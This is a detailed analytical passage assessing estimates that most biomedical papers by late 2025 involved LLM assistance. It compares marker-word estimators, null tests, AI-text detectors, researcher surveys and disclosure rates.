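In the astronomy papers, marker words had become 2.6 times as common per thousand words by 2025, while the neutral words had hardly changed. The null test shows that the estimator can't distinguish these two cases, which is a serious failure, but it doesn't show that the marker signal is false. Subtracting one result from the other therefore wouldn't show that astronomers don't use LLMs.

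Saad and Ting also changed their own model to record only whether a paper contains a marker, and this gave 47% too. They fitted the variants of their model with a faster approximation that runs 13 points too high, so this result should be compared with 67%, not with their main estimate of 54% as they do. The simplification therefore lowers the estimate by 20 points, not 7. Their second word list, which they drew from astronomy papers instead of borrowing it from other fields, gives 80%, which should also be compared with 67%.

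Longer papers probably don't fully explain the failed test, because steady growth in length shouldn't cause a method that extends a trend to fail. As papers get longer, the share without any of the words shrinks by less each year. A straight line keeps falling at the same rate, so it predicts too few such papers and makes the estimate of LLM use too low.

For example, suppose astronomy papers grew by 190 words every year and 5% of papers in 2020 contained none of the words in a set. If the words occurred at random and at a constant rate, a line fitted to 2018–2022 would give an LLM share of about −22% for 2025. The result of +51% must therefore come from papers growing faster after 2022 or from some other problem. Saad and Ting give the median length only for 2015 and 2025, so it isn't clear whether growth sped up. If it did, LLMs may have contributed, since they make it easy to write more.

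The neutral words may also be too common for a fair test. Nearly every astronomy paper must contain at least one of the ten, which include "observed", "measured" and "sample". Papers with none of them are so rare that a tiny change in their number looks like a large LLM share. If an average paper contained six of these words, scattered at random, an unexpected 12% increase in length would halve the number of papers without any. Holzwarth and colleagues reject any set of words that is expected to appear in at least 99.9% of papers or that has too large a standard error. Saad and Ting don't report whether their neutral words would have passed those checks.

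The result for the hedges is harder to dismiss, because Saad and Ting chose hedges that were about as common as the markers. But the hedges include "significant", a word Geng and Trotta found ChatGPT overuses, so LLM use may have caused some of the rise in hedges. Saad and Ting also raise this possibility.

### Could longer papers explain the 89%?

Nobody appears to have published a similar null test on PMC papers, and Holzwarth and colleagues do not seem to have replied as of early December 2026. Their preprint reports how long the papers are, but not how the length changed from year to year.

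Papers would have to be much longer than expected for length alone to explain the drop in papers without markers. With the 251-word set from the country comparison, about 16% of papers in 2025 should have contained no marker, but only 5% did. If markers appeared at random and at a constant rate, papers would have to be about 64% longer than the trend implied to produce this drop. For the larger set behind the 89%, they would have to be 56% to 74% longer if the trend line predicts that 95% to 98% of papers contain a marker. Marker words tend to cluster in certain papers, which would raise the required increase. Astronomy papers grew by 42% in ten years, so an unexpected increase of this size in three years is very unlikely.

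The estimates from 255-word crops also show that paper length can't be the main explanation. The estimate for Discussion crops in December 2025 was 68%. At least 95% of Discussions have 510 words or more, so nearly every crop is the full 255 words, however long the paper is. A paper with an LLM-assisted Discussion is itself LLM-assisted, so this gives an estimate of about two-thirds of papers that doesn't depend on their length, though it still depends on the extended line.

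Lee found that Korean abstracts from 2026 contained about a tenth more distinct words than abstracts of the same length from 2022, which makes any given word more likely to appear. Correcting for this lowered Lee's largest single-word gap from 16.1 to 13.8 percentage points. But much of the increase in variety may come from LLMs. Abstracts that LLMs wrote from a title had a much more varied vocabulary than human ones, and those they rewrote had a somewhat more varied one, while polishing made no difference.

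Longer papers could still account for part of the 89%. The estimate depends on how rare marker-free papers have become, so anything else that makes them rarer would be counted as LLM use. The table shows, in percentages, what the true LLM share would be if something else had made marker-free papers rarer among those written without LLMs. This calculation is not in the preprint.

| Reduction from other causes | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
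|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 77 | 89 |
| 20 | 40 | 71 | 86 |
| 50 | 4 | 54 | 78 |
| 75 | 0 | 8 | 56 |

The 51% result for neutral words in astronomy corresponds roughly to the 50% row. If the biomedical papers had an error that large, the estimate for December 2025 would fall only to 78%, but the estimate for 2024 would fall almost to zero. The actual error for 2024 should be smaller because that year is closer to the data used to fit the line. Even so, the high final estimate is more reliable than the lower ones before it, and the curve may show growth starting earlier than it did.

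Holzwarth and colleagues could test this with data they already have, because their filtered collection includes about 408,000 papers from before 2017. They could fit a line to five early years, such as 2012 to 2016, and run the estimator on 2019, when the estimate should be zero. They could also run it on neutral words for 2025 to see whether the astronomy problem affects biomedicine too.

### Choosing the highest bound

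The estimate is the highest of 19 bounds. This tends to push it up, because the highest bound is more likely to come from a word set whose extended line happens to be too low.

Lee's estimates of 41.9% for 2025 and 72.1% for 2026 avoid this problem because Lee chose the word sets on one half of the Korean journals and applied them to the other. When Lee used the same half for both steps, the estimates rose to 48.6% and 81.1%. These increases of 6.7 and 9.0 points include some chance variation between the two halves. But the word sets chosen this way had standard errors above the allowed limit on the other half, so they were selected partly by luck.

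The bias is probably smaller in the biomedical study. Each of Lee's halves had 16,000 to 20,000 abstracts a year, while the PMC sample has roughly 130,000 papers a year. Holzwarth and colleagues also fixed their list of marker words in advance and chose the threshold using data from all of 2025, not just December. However, a larger sample reduces the noise in the counts but doesn't correct a line that is too low, and the method would still favour the set whose error raises the estimate most. Splitting the PMC journals in the same way would show how much this matters.

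Papers from the same journal tend to resemble one another, which could make the standard errors too small. This made little difference in Lee's data, where resampling whole journals gave a 95% interval for 2026 of 68.6% to 75.0%, compared with 69.2% to 75.0% from the usual formula.

### People who pick up LLM vocabulary

The estimate will also be too high if people who read a lot of LLM prose start to write like it. This already seems to be happening in speech. Lee describes a 2024 study in which Yakura and colleagues examined hundreds of thousands of hours of podcasts and academic talks. They combined comparison series to estimate how word use would have changed without ChatGPT, a method called synthetic control. They found that words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve", abruptly became more common in spontaneous English after its release. People in spontaneous conversation aren't reading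 out LLM text, so some of them must have picked up the words.

Lee's data contain a possible example in writing. The Korean word for "structural" appeared in 2.4% of abstracts in 2022 and 15.1% in 2026, but the five models Lee tested never used it in more than 6% of their abstracts. Korean researchers may have taken up the word themselves, or they may be using other models that produce it more often.

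Another of Lee's tests suggests whole abstracts are changing style at once. In 2019, abstracts with at least one of five rising marker words were about as likely as others to contain a plain Korean verb meaning "take a look at" (20.8% versus 20.3%). By 2026, they were much less likely to contain it (7.3% versus 12.7%). LLMs rewriting whole abstracts would produce this pattern, but people picking up one word at a time probably wouldn't. People who had adopted the entire style would also produce it, so the test can't distinguish their writing from LLM rewriting.

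Holzwarth and colleagues may well be right that in 2025 LLMs still had little effect on the vocabulary of people who don't use them, since marker words spread very quickly and changed as new models came out. If this effect had made marker-free papers 20% rarer among those people, the December estimate would be 86% instead of 89%. The problem will get worse as researchers spend more years reading LLM-assisted papers and the 2018–2022 trend becomes a poorer guide to how people write without LLMs.

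### A changing mix of papers

The expected frequency of marker words also depends on which countries the papers come from, because papers from native-English countries used to contain these words more often than papers from other countries. The line already accounts for any steady change in this mix. If the share of papers from the other countries rose faster after 2022 than before, the line would predict too many marker words and the estimate would be too low. If that share grew more slowly or fell, the estimate would be too high.

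The effect of the country mix is probably small. If papers from the other countries made up five percentage points more of the 2025 total than the earlier trend implied, the estimate from the 251-word set would be only about one point too low. (The preprint doesn't report how the mix changed, so this is only an illustration.)

Changes in the mix of journals or in their formatting could matter more. When Lee first ran the Korean analysis on a year before ChatGPT, phrases such as "conclusion and suggestions" appeared 33 times as often as expected, because some journals had started using section labels in their abstracts. After Lee removed the labels, differences between journals had little effect. Counting every journal equally changed the excess ratios of the rising words by less than 11%, and limiting the analysis to the 1,238 journals present in every year gave similar results. Holzwarth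 and colleagues report no such check for PMC, where a few very large journals supply a substantial share of the papers.

### How the errors balance

Some errors make the estimate too low. Authors delete marker words, newer models use some of them less, and a lightly edited paper may never have contained any. The fading signal in astronomy suggests how much this could matter. Suppose the line predicts that 95% of papers would contain a marker without LLMs, which means an average of about three markers per paper if they occur at random. If LLM-assisted papers had 3.5 times as many, practically all would contain at least one. If they had only 1.5 times as many, about 1.1% would contain none, and the estimator would report 78% even if every author used an LLM.

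Errors that miss LLM use can lower the December 2025 estimate by at most 11 percentage points. Errors that inflate the estimate have no such limit, and they can compound. If longer papers, borrowed vocabulary and a lucky choice of word set each reduced the share of marker-free papers by a fifth, together they would reduce it by almost half. The true share of papers written or edited with LLMs would then be about 79%, or somewhat higher if the method also missed some lightly edited papers.

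The 89% estimate is therefore more likely too high than too low, but the error is probably too small to change the conclusion that most biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 involved an LLM. None of the known errors seems large enough by itself to bring the true share down to 50%. That would require a 4.5-fold error in the expected share of marker-free papers, and even the failed astronomy test, taken at face value, implies only a twofold error.

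## Why the figure is higher than earlier word-based estimates

About a year before the 89% estimate appeared, members of the same team estimated that LLMs were used in at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts. About half of the difference between the two figures comes from the new estimate covering later papers. The rest comes mostly from using a new formula and searching whole papers instead of abstracts.

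### From 13.5% to 89%

The 13.5% estimate is for abstracts from 2024. The new estimator gives 31% for abstracts from that year and 52% for full papers. Its estimate for full papers rises to 77% for 2025 and 89% for December 2025.

Kobak and colleagues got 13.5% by measuring a frequency gap in PubMed abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues got 31% by dividing the gap by the share of abstracts that would have contained no marker word without LLMs. They also chose the set of words that gave the highest result after this correction, extended a five-year trend instead of a two-year one, and used only PMC research articles with the four standard sections.

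The formula probably accounts for most of this increase. In Lee's Korean abstracts, the new estimator gave 2.0 to 2.2 times the frequency gap, and the same factor would raise 13.5% to about 27–30%. The other changes would then account for only a few points. The switch to PMC probably pushed the figure up, because the 2024 gap was 20 points or more at the open-access publishers MDPI and Frontiers. The 31% is also close to the earlier team's informal guess of above 30%.

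The estimate rises from 31% to 52% only because more text is examined, since the formula, the papers and the year are the same. A full paper is about 20 times as long as an abstract, and a trace anywhere in it is enough for the paper to count. Examining a random 255-word crop from each 2024 paper gives an estimate of 21%.

Growing paper length could distort the result. Saad and Ting attribute the estimator's failure on astronomy papers to moving it from abstracts to texts about thirty times as long, not to the arithmetic.

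The increases to 77% and then 89% come from the later dates. The only other change is that the December figure uses a line through 60 monthly points instead of five yearly ones. The estimates for full papers and abstracts both rose by 37 percentage points from 2024 to December 2025, with abstracts rising from 31% in 2024 to 53% in 2025 and 68% in December. Searching the full paper instead of only the abstract adds 21 points in both 2024 and December 2025.

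When measured the same way at both dates, LLM use grew by a factor of 2.2 in abstracts and 1.7 in full papers in under two years. Comparing 13.5% with 89% would overstate that growth as more than sixfold.

### What other groups measured

In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, Gray counted how many more papers than expected contained a few chosen words. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall tracked a similar short list. Geng and Trotta (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Transforming Academics' Writing Style?*, compared published abstracts with abstracts they had an LLM revise, and Liang and colleagues also used samples of LLM text. Siler compared the density of marker words in papers from before and after ChatGPT.

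| Study | Period | Papers | Text | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | 2024 | PubMed | Abstracts | Frequency gap | 13.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | 2024 | PMC research articles | Abstracts | Corrected gap | 31% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | 2024 | PMC research articles | Full papers | Corrected gap | 52% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | 2025 | PMC research articles | Full papers | Corrected gap | 77% |
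| Holzwarth and colleagues | December 2025 | PMC research articles | Full papers | Corrected gap | 89% |
| Gray | 2024 | Dimensions, all fields | Full text where available | Frequency gap, two of eight words | 12% |
| Kousha and Thelwall | 2024 | PMC | Full text | Rise in one word since 2022 | 16% |
| Liang and colleagues, first version | Early 2024 | arXiv computer science | Abstracts | Mixture model, share of sentences | 18% |
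| Liang and colleagues | September 2024 | arXiv computer science | Abstracts | Mixture model, share of sentences | 22.5% |
| Geng and Trotta | October 2023 to January 2024 | arXiv computer science | Abstracts | Mixture model, relative to one prompt | 35% |
| Siler | 2023 | Four publishers | Full papers | Overlap of marker rates | 12% |
| Siler | 2024 | Four publishers | Full papers | Overlap of marker rates | 36% |
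| Siler | 2025 | Four publishers | Full papers | Overlap of marker rates | 57% |

Holzwarth and colleagues say that frequency gaps and Siler's method both underestimate LLM use. The underestimate follows from the algebra for frequency gaps, but for Siler's method it depends on how much the marker rates of assisted and unassisted papers overlap.

### Counting papers with a few chosen words

Gray searched Dimensions, a database that covers all fields of research, for articles containing at least two of eight words: "additionally", "crucial", "valuable", "invaluable", "methodically", "noteworthy", "pivotal" and "strategically". To estimate how many such articles there would have been without LLMs, Gray took the fastest yearly growth in their share up to 2022, which was 11.5%, and assumed it continued for two more years. That gave about 849,000 articles for 2024, but the search found 1,580,000.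 The surplus of 731,000 is 12.2% of all 2024 articles.

By the mixture equation, a surplus like this equals β × (p_LLM − p_human), where β is the true share of LLM-assisted papers. If p_human is right, the surplus can't be larger than β, so Holzwarth and colleagues are correct that a frequency gap is a minimum. But the equation alone doesn't determine how far the gap is below β. Gray's 12.2% is consistent with a true share of 14% if every LLM-assisted paper contains two of the eight words, and with 52% if only 38% of them do.

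Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference between their 2024 figures and the earlier ones of 12% to 16% to this underestimation. The missing correction explains only a little of it. Gray's counts imply that 26% of articles contained two of the words in 2024, when 14% would have been expected to. Putting these values into the biomedical formula raises the estimate from 12% to 14%. The formula gives 17% for articles with any one of "additionally", "crucial" and "valuable", and that is the highest result for any of Gray's word groups. (These calculations are not in either study.)

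The choice of words matters much more. For PMC abstracts from December 2025, the same biomedical formula gives 11% with the 200 rarest marker words, 25% with "these" alone and 68% with the set the team selected. A short list of unusual words misses most LLM-assisted texts, because an LLM can revise a text without using any of them.

Searching Dimensions probably lowered Gray's figure too. Gray reports that the word "these" appeared in almost 60% of articles from 2023. A full-length research paper in English would almost certainly contain it, so many records must have no searchable full text, be very short or be in another language. When Gray searched only titles and abstracts, the largest surplus was 6.3%, about half the full-text figure.

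Gray's baseline was also deliberately cautious, because it assumed that the share of articles with two of the words would have grown after 2022 anyway. Had it assumed no growth, the surplus would have been about 15%, or about three points higher.

The mix of fields doesn't seem to explain the low figure. Between 2022 and 2024, articles with two of the words became about 2.1 times as common in the biomedical and clinical sciences and 2.3 times as common across all fields.

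Gray also searched for "red", "blue" and "yellow", which there is no obvious reason for LLMs to favour, and found a surplus of only 0.6%. This is somewhat reassuring after the failed test in astronomy, but the share of articles with at least one of the colours rose by about 9% in two years, and the cautious baseline already included most of that rise. With no allowance for growth, the biomedical formula would convert the full rise into a false LLM share of only about 3%. The colours appear in only about a quarter of the articles, though. The biomedical estimator uses sets of words that appear in nearly all full papers, which makes it far more sensitive to small errors.

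The 16% from Kousha and Thelwall comes from one term, "underscore" and its other forms, which appeared in 3.6% of PMC papers in 2022 and about 20% in 2024. Kousha and Thelwall tracked 12 terms in six databases and gave no combined figure, so the 16% is not an estimate of overall LLM use. Holzwarth and colleagues list the 16% as an estimate for Dimensions, OpenAlex and PMC, but the term reached only about 11% of papers in Dimensions.

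The correction raises this figure only from 16% to 17%, because "underscore" was so rare before ChatGPT. But the word kept spreading. Among PMC research papers, the share using it in the main text rose from 3.2% in 2022 to 29.9% in the first seven months of 2025. If its use would otherwise have stayed level, that is a gap of 27 points from a single verb. If authors used LLMs on 77% of these papers, about 38% of the assisted papers would have to contain "underscore", which seems plausible.

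The same data suggest that leaving out reviews didn't inflate the 89%. In 2025, "underscore" appeared in a higher share of PMC reviews (44%) than of research papers, although reviews are also longer.

### Comparing papers with samples of LLM text

A mixture model needs an estimate of how LLM text differs from human text. Geng and Trotta gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, thousands of arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT with the instruction "revise the following sentences" and measured how much each word's frequency changed. In computer science abstracts, "significant" became twice as common, while "is" became 14% rarer and "are" 17% rarer.

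Geng and Trotta assumed that without LLMs each word would have stayed at its average frequency from earlier years. If authors ran a share η of abstracts through a model, a word's frequency should change by η times the change measured in a sample of abstracts run through the model. Geng and Trotta found the η that best fitted many words at once, including words that had become rarer, which the biomedical method ignores. They estimated η at about 35% for computer science, between 10% and 20% for astrophysics and condensed-matter physics, and much less for mathematics.

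This estimate depends on the instruction given to the LLM. Suppose "significant" became 35% more common in real abstracts. If the LLM doubles the word's frequency, the estimated share of abstracts written or edited with an LLM is 35%. If a different instruction makes the LLM triple the frequency, the estimate drops to 17.5%.

Geng and Trotta tested this with abstracts that GPT-3.5 had processed under a second instruction, "Please rewrite the following paragraph from an academic paper". They mixed these with untouched abstracts in known proportions and applied the model based on the first instruction. Most of the estimates were too high, probably because the second instruction changed the wording more. The errors were small when few of the abstracts were LLM-revised. Geng and Trotta call their result "LLM impact" instead of a proportion and note that it could exceed 100% if authors use instructions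 that change the text more than those in the study did.

Liang and colleagues used LLM samples that a model had written from outlines. These samples probably differ more from human prose than human text revised by an LLM does, so a given change in published abstracts leads to a lower estimate. They tested their method on papers from 2022 mixed with known amounts of LLM text, from 0 to 25%, and the error was always below 3.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the calculation works, but it can't show whether scientists use LLMs in the way that produced the samples.

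Holzwarth and colleagues cite the estimates of 18% and 35% for computer science abstracts in early 2024 as evidence that such estimates depend strongly on prompts and models. That is probably right, but the two studies also measured different things. Liang and colleagues counted sentences, not abstracts, so their figure would be lower even if both groups had used the same samples. For example, if authors who use an LLM have it rewrite half the sentences in an abstract, 18% of sentences corresponds to 36% of abstracts. The second-prompt test is better evidence that prompts affect the estimate, because only the instruction changed.

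These figures are lower than 89% mostly because they cover earlier papers. The biomedical estimator gives 9% for PMC abstracts from 2023 and 31% for those from 2024, so the computer science estimates for early 2024 were not low for their time. Computer scientists probably adopted LLMs earlier than most biomedical researchers, and preprints appear sooner than journal articles.

The mixture model gives a lower figure for journals closer to biomedicine. Liang and colleagues estimated 8.9% for abstracts in the Nature portfolio in September 2024, and Kobak and colleagues found a frequency gap of about 10 points for Nature family journals that year. The two results are close, but true use may have been higher because both methods miss some LLM-assisted abstracts.

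### Comparing marker rates before and after ChatGPT

Siler's figures come closest to the biomedical ones. They cover 7.3 million full articles from Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS, published between 2020 and 2025. Siler identified 228 words whose use rose sharply after 2022 in a way that fits LLM output, and scored each article by how often those words occurred relative to its length. The resulting estimates are 12% for 2023, 36% for 2024 and 57% for 2025.

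According to Holzwarth and colleagues, Siler's method compares the distributions of marker rates before and after 2022 and counts papers outside the overlap as LLM-influenced. They argue that this gives too low a figure because it assumes that human and LLM-assisted papers never have the same marker rate. But a paper lightly edited with an LLM can have fewer markers than a human-written paper whose author often uses "crucial" and "notably".

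If the calculation works as they describe, their argument can be made exact. Let f be the distribution of marker rates among unassisted papers and g the distribution among assisted ones. The papers from a later year then follow the mixture (1 − β)f + βg. The part of this mixture that lies above f is:

measured share = β × (1 − overlap of f and g)

For example, if 50% of all papers are LLM-assisted and the two distributions overlap by 30%, the method gives 35%. It can give the true share only if the distributions don't overlap.

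This makes Siler's figure a minimum only if unassisted papers still use the 228 words as often as papers did before ChatGPT. If use of these words also rose for other reasons and Siler didn't correct for it, that rise would count as LLM influence and could cancel or outweigh the underestimate.

The biomedical estimates for full papers are 19% for 2023, 52% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. Siler's estimates are lower, at 63%, 69% and 74% of those values respectively. Given the standard errors, a constant ratio of about 0.7 would fit all three years. A fairly steady overlap of around 30% between assisted and unassisted papers would produce this pattern. So would lower LLM use at the four publishers, or a biomedical estimator that overestimates LLM use. These figures aren't enough to distinguish the three explanations.

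Part of the difference is probably that the biomedical method can detect LLM use from a smaller amount of edited text. One LLM-edited paragraph can be enough for it to count a paper, but that paragraph hardly changes the rate of marker words in a 5,000-word article, so the article would likely stay within Siler's range for ordinary human writing.

Because Siler scores articles by rate, growing paper length can't explain the 57% for 2025.

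## What detectors, surveys and authors' disclosures show

Evidence that doesn't depend on marker words mostly gives figures well below 89%. One detector found AI-written passages in about one biomedical paper in eight. In surveys, the share of researchers who say they use AI on their writing ranges from 8% to just over 70%. In most studies of disclosure, fewer than 6% of papers mention using AI. But these figures measure different things, and most of them could be right even if the 89% estimate is also right.

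### How the Pangram study worked

Richard She ran Pangram, a neural network trained to recognise AI-written text, on 5,077 papers from 2025 and found AI-written passages in 12.4% of them. He excluded the Methods, acknowledgements, references, figure legends and tables. Pangram scored the remaining text in overlapping windows, and he counted a paper as containing AI-written text if at least one window was flagged.

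Pangram flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.3%, and false alarms can explain very little of this figure. A detector used in this way must very rarely flag human-written text. If it wrongly flagged 1% of windows and each paper had ten separate ones, almost 10% of human-written papers would contain a flagged window.

To see what Pangram misses, Richard She took ten papers from 2021, removed the abstract, introduction or discussion, and had LLMs write the missing section from the rest of the paper. Pangram recognised every section by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as fully AI-generated. It recognised fewer of those by GPT-5.1, which had just come out: 7 of 10 abstracts, 8 of 10 introductions and 9 of 10 discussions.

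These tests cover only sections that an LLM wrote from scratch, so they don't show how often Pangram would flag a paragraph that a scientist wrote and an LLM polished. Richard She also cites a technical report by Bradley Emi and Max Spero, who helped him get access to Pangram. He says the detector still works against "humanizers", programs that disguise AI text as human writing, but detecting disguised AI text is a different problem from recognising human writing with a few AI corrections.

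### Why light editing can escape a detector

An author who has an LLM correct the grammar on a page keeps most of the original sentences. A few changed words may barely affect a detector's score for a window several hundred words long. The word-count method can pick up these changes because it adds them up across the whole collection.

Pangram's scores suggest that it missed some LLM use. Intermediate scores, too low to be flagged, were more common in 2025 than in earlier years. Richard She thinks authors started with AI-generated text and revised it heavily, but human text with some AI editing might produce similar scores.

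Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*. They ran another detector, Originality.AI, on 7,251 articles published in *JAMA Network Open* between January 2022 and March 2025. In 15 of these, the authors disclosed using an LLM to draft or edit the text, but the detector flagged only six. It was used to identify articles in which more than 10% of the text was AI-generated, so some of the other nine may have contained too little.

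The same detector flagged 11.3% of the articles from March 2025. If it catches 40% of LLM-assisted articles, the true share would be about 28%. But the 40% is based on only 15 articles, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 16% to 68%, which would put the true share between about 17% and 70%. (This calculation is not in the study and ignores false alarms, which affected at most 2.2% of articles in any month before LLMs became popular.) Of the biomedical estimates for full papers, the 52% for 2024 is in the upper part of that range and the 77% for 2025 is just above it.

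Detectors may also flag text that an LLM only polished. According to Wang (王), Andrew Gray of University College London says detectors can't distinguish such text from fully generated text. The 12.4% may therefore include papers in which an LLM wrote no passages.

Richard She's figure covers all of 2025, so it should be compared with the 77% estimate for that year, not the 89% for December. If both figures are right and the two sets of papers are similar, about one in six LLM-assisted papers contains a passage that Pangram flags as AI-written. However, his 13 journals include *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, where flagged passages were very rare, so the two sets are not that similar and the proportion may be higher in ordinary journals.

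The results by country suggest that LLM-assisted papers differ in how much of the text comes from the LLM. Pangram flagged 32% of papers whose senior author's institution was in South Korea, 26% for China and 7.4% for the United States. The word-count estimates for the same countries are 85%, 82% and 39%. The flagged share is 38% of the word-count estimate in South Korea but 19% in the US. This fits the idea that researchers in English-speaking countries mostly use LLMs for light editing, although authors from different countries may also publish in different journals.

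Holzwarth and colleagues chose not to rely on detectors because the existing studies covered 2023, when LLM use was lower, and because detectors are often inaccurate. Richard She's figure is for 2025, so the first objection doesn't apply to it. Many detectors are inaccurate, but Pangram's clean result on papers from 2021 rules out frequent false alarms on ordinary scientific writing. A better explanation for She's low figure is that Pangram misses light editing by LLMs.

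Results also depend on whether a study checks submitted manuscripts or published papers. When Evanko and Di Natale used Pangram on manuscripts submitted to cancer journals in 2024, it flagged 23% of abstracts, but Richard She found almost no AI text in papers published from 2022 to 2024. Publication delays explain part of the difference, since many manuscripts submitted in 2024 came out in 2025. Many submitted manuscripts are also never published in those journals, and these may contain more AI text than the published ones.

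### What researchers say in surveys

Holzwarth and colleagues compare their estimate with ten surveys that asked about uses of LLMs likely to change a paper's wording. The ten include surveys by Nature, the publisher Wiley, Ng and colleagues, Liao and colleagues, Mohammadi and colleagues, and Mishra and colleagues. The table uses the dates and sample sizes that Holzwarth and colleagues give.

| Survey | Answers collected | Respondents | Use | Share |
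|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues | July–August 2023 | 2,165 PubMed authors | Writing or editing manuscripts | 22% |
| Liao and colleagues | November 2023–April 2024 | 816 researchers | Fixing grammar or rephrasing | 50% |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | January–March 2024 | 2,021 researchers | Proofreading drafts | 17% |
| Nature | March–May 2024 | 5,229 researchers | Editing their own paper | 28% |
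| Nature | March–May 2024 | 5,229 researchers | Writing the first draft | 8% |
| Mishra and colleagues | April–June 2024 | 226 medical researchers | Revision and editing | 8% |
| Wiley | July–August 2025 | 341–557 people in academia, healthcare and other sectors | Writing assistance, such as copyediting or translation | Over 70% |

Holzwarth and colleagues say their estimates are consistent with the range in these surveys. That is weak support, because surveys about much the same task, taken within a few months of each other, gave answers from 8% to 50%. The closest match in subject and date is the survey by Ng and colleagues, in which 22% of PubMed authors said in mid-2023 that they used LLMs to write or edit manuscripts. The word-count estimate for full papers from 2023 is 19%.

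Nature's survey, published in May 2025, also found that 8% of respondents had used AI to translate their paper. Some respondents probably chose more than one of editing, translating and drafting, so between 28% and 44% had used AI for at least one of them. That is lower than the 52% estimated for papers from 2024.

The Wiley figure of over 70% is the most important for the 2025 estimate, but there is reason to doubt it. Wiley's press release *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025) reports that 84% of 2,430 researchers surveyed used AI in some way, but only 62% used it for research and publication tasks. Copyediting a manuscript seems to be a publication task, so it is odd that over 70% used AI for writing assistance.

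The most likely explanation is that only some participants answered the writing question, since Holzwarth and colleagues give a sample of 341 to 557 people per question. The share of all respondents who used AI for writing would be about 44% if only people who already used AI for research or publication answered the question, but would still be 70% if Wiley chose those people at random. It isn't clear from Wiley's release which was the case.

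### Why survey answers and paper counts differ

Surveys estimate the share of researchers who use LLMs, while the 89% is a share of papers. The share of papers can be much higher, because a paper with eight authors counts as LLM-assisted if one of them used an LLM. It can also be lower, because someone who has edited one paper with an LLM may answer yes to a survey and then write the next five without one.

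Nature's poll *Scientists have a bad case of AI FOMO* (2026) illustrates the first effect. Of 1,907 respondents, 25% used AI tools in their research every day and 34% never used them. If two randomly chosen researchers worked on the text of each paper, neither would be an AI user for only 12% of papers (0.34 × 0.34). The other 88% would have at least one AI user, though that person might not have used it for writing. An estimate as high as 89% is therefore compatible with a third of scientists never using AI.

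Holzwarth and colleagues suspect that people use LLMs more than they admit in surveys. This seems likely for drafting, which many researchers disapprove of, but it is less clear for editing, which few would have had much reason to hide. In Nature's 2025 survey, 90% of respondents were comfortable with AI for editing or translation, but only 28% said they had used it to edit a paper, according to a summary by the World Economic Forum.

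Self-selection could push survey results in either direction. Researchers who like AI may be more willing to answer a publisher's questions about it. But Nature recruited respondents for its 2026 poll through its website, social media and a newsletter, and 48% of them felt negative about AI, while 30% felt positive. People who dislike AI probably use it less, so the poll would understate its use if they were more likely to answer.

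Other recent surveys cover AI in general, so they are a poor check on an estimate of LLM-assisted writing. In the survey described by Trivedi and colleagues, 69% of 1,017 researchers used AI frequently or occasionally in research or publishing. In a 2025 survey of 3,200 researchers by the publisher Elsevier, described in Cursor's *Elsevier reports*, the figure was 58%. Wiley's figure for the same year was 84%. The wording and choice of respondents can evidently shift the result by more than 20 percentage points.

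### How often authors disclose LLM use

He and Bu (2025) report the lowest disclosure rate, in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*. They searched the full texts of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

He and Bu probably missed some disclosures, because they counted only those in the Methods and acknowledgements. They examined journals' rules and found that the second most common place for a disclosure was a section just before the references. Some journals asked for it in the cover letter or submission system, where readers never see it.

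Saad and Ting searched the full text of astronomy papers for statements that the authors had used an LLM for writing or editing. They found such statements in 0.81% of papers from 2025, but they estimate that 54% of that year's papers carry a trace of LLM use. That is about one disclosure for every 66 papers with a trace. The number of papers with a disclosure rose from 38 in 2024 to 153 in 2025, and was 175 in the first half of 2026.

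Saad and Ting checked 150 papers in which their search had found no disclosure and confirmed that none had one. They conclude that the search misses a disclosure in fewer than 2% of papers, but 2% is more than twice the share in which they found one. If the search did miss 2%, there would be one disclosure for about every 19 papers with a trace.

Authors disclose AI use more often when journals ask every author directly. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues studied 13 journals in the American Medical Association's JAMA Network, which require authors to answer a question about AI. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues studied 49 BMJ Group journals that also ask authors about AI.

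| Study | Papers | Period | Where authors disclosed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 published papers | Since 2023 | Methods or acknowledgements | 0.1% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open* | January 2022–March 2025 | Acknowledgements | 0.2% |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy papers on arXiv | 2025 | Anywhere in the text | 0.81% |
| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submissions to JAMA Network journals | September 2023–May 2025 | Required question | 2.7% |
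| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions to BMJ Group journals | April–November 2024 | Required question | 5.7% |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives a much higher figure. In *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, Abrishami reports that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge LLM use, close to the share that acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The 17% may include LLM use for code and data analysis, in which case the rate for writing alone is lower. The analysis dates from 2026, so it may also cover more recent papers than the other studies.

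Two of the studies include *JAMA Network Open*, and together they show how much the disclosure rate depends on where authors disclose. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of manuscripts submitted to the journal, but only 0.2% of its published articles disclosed LLM help with the writing. Some of the published articles predate ChatGPT. Even if all 15 disclosures were in articles published after the journal began asking about AI use, the rate would be only about 0.4%, a tenth of the rate among submissions.

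There are several possible reasons for this tenfold difference:

- **Kind of use.** The submission question covers any use of AI to create or edit a manuscript. In the JAMA journals as a whole, only half of the authors who declared AI use gave language and editing as the reason, while 12% named data analysis and statistics.
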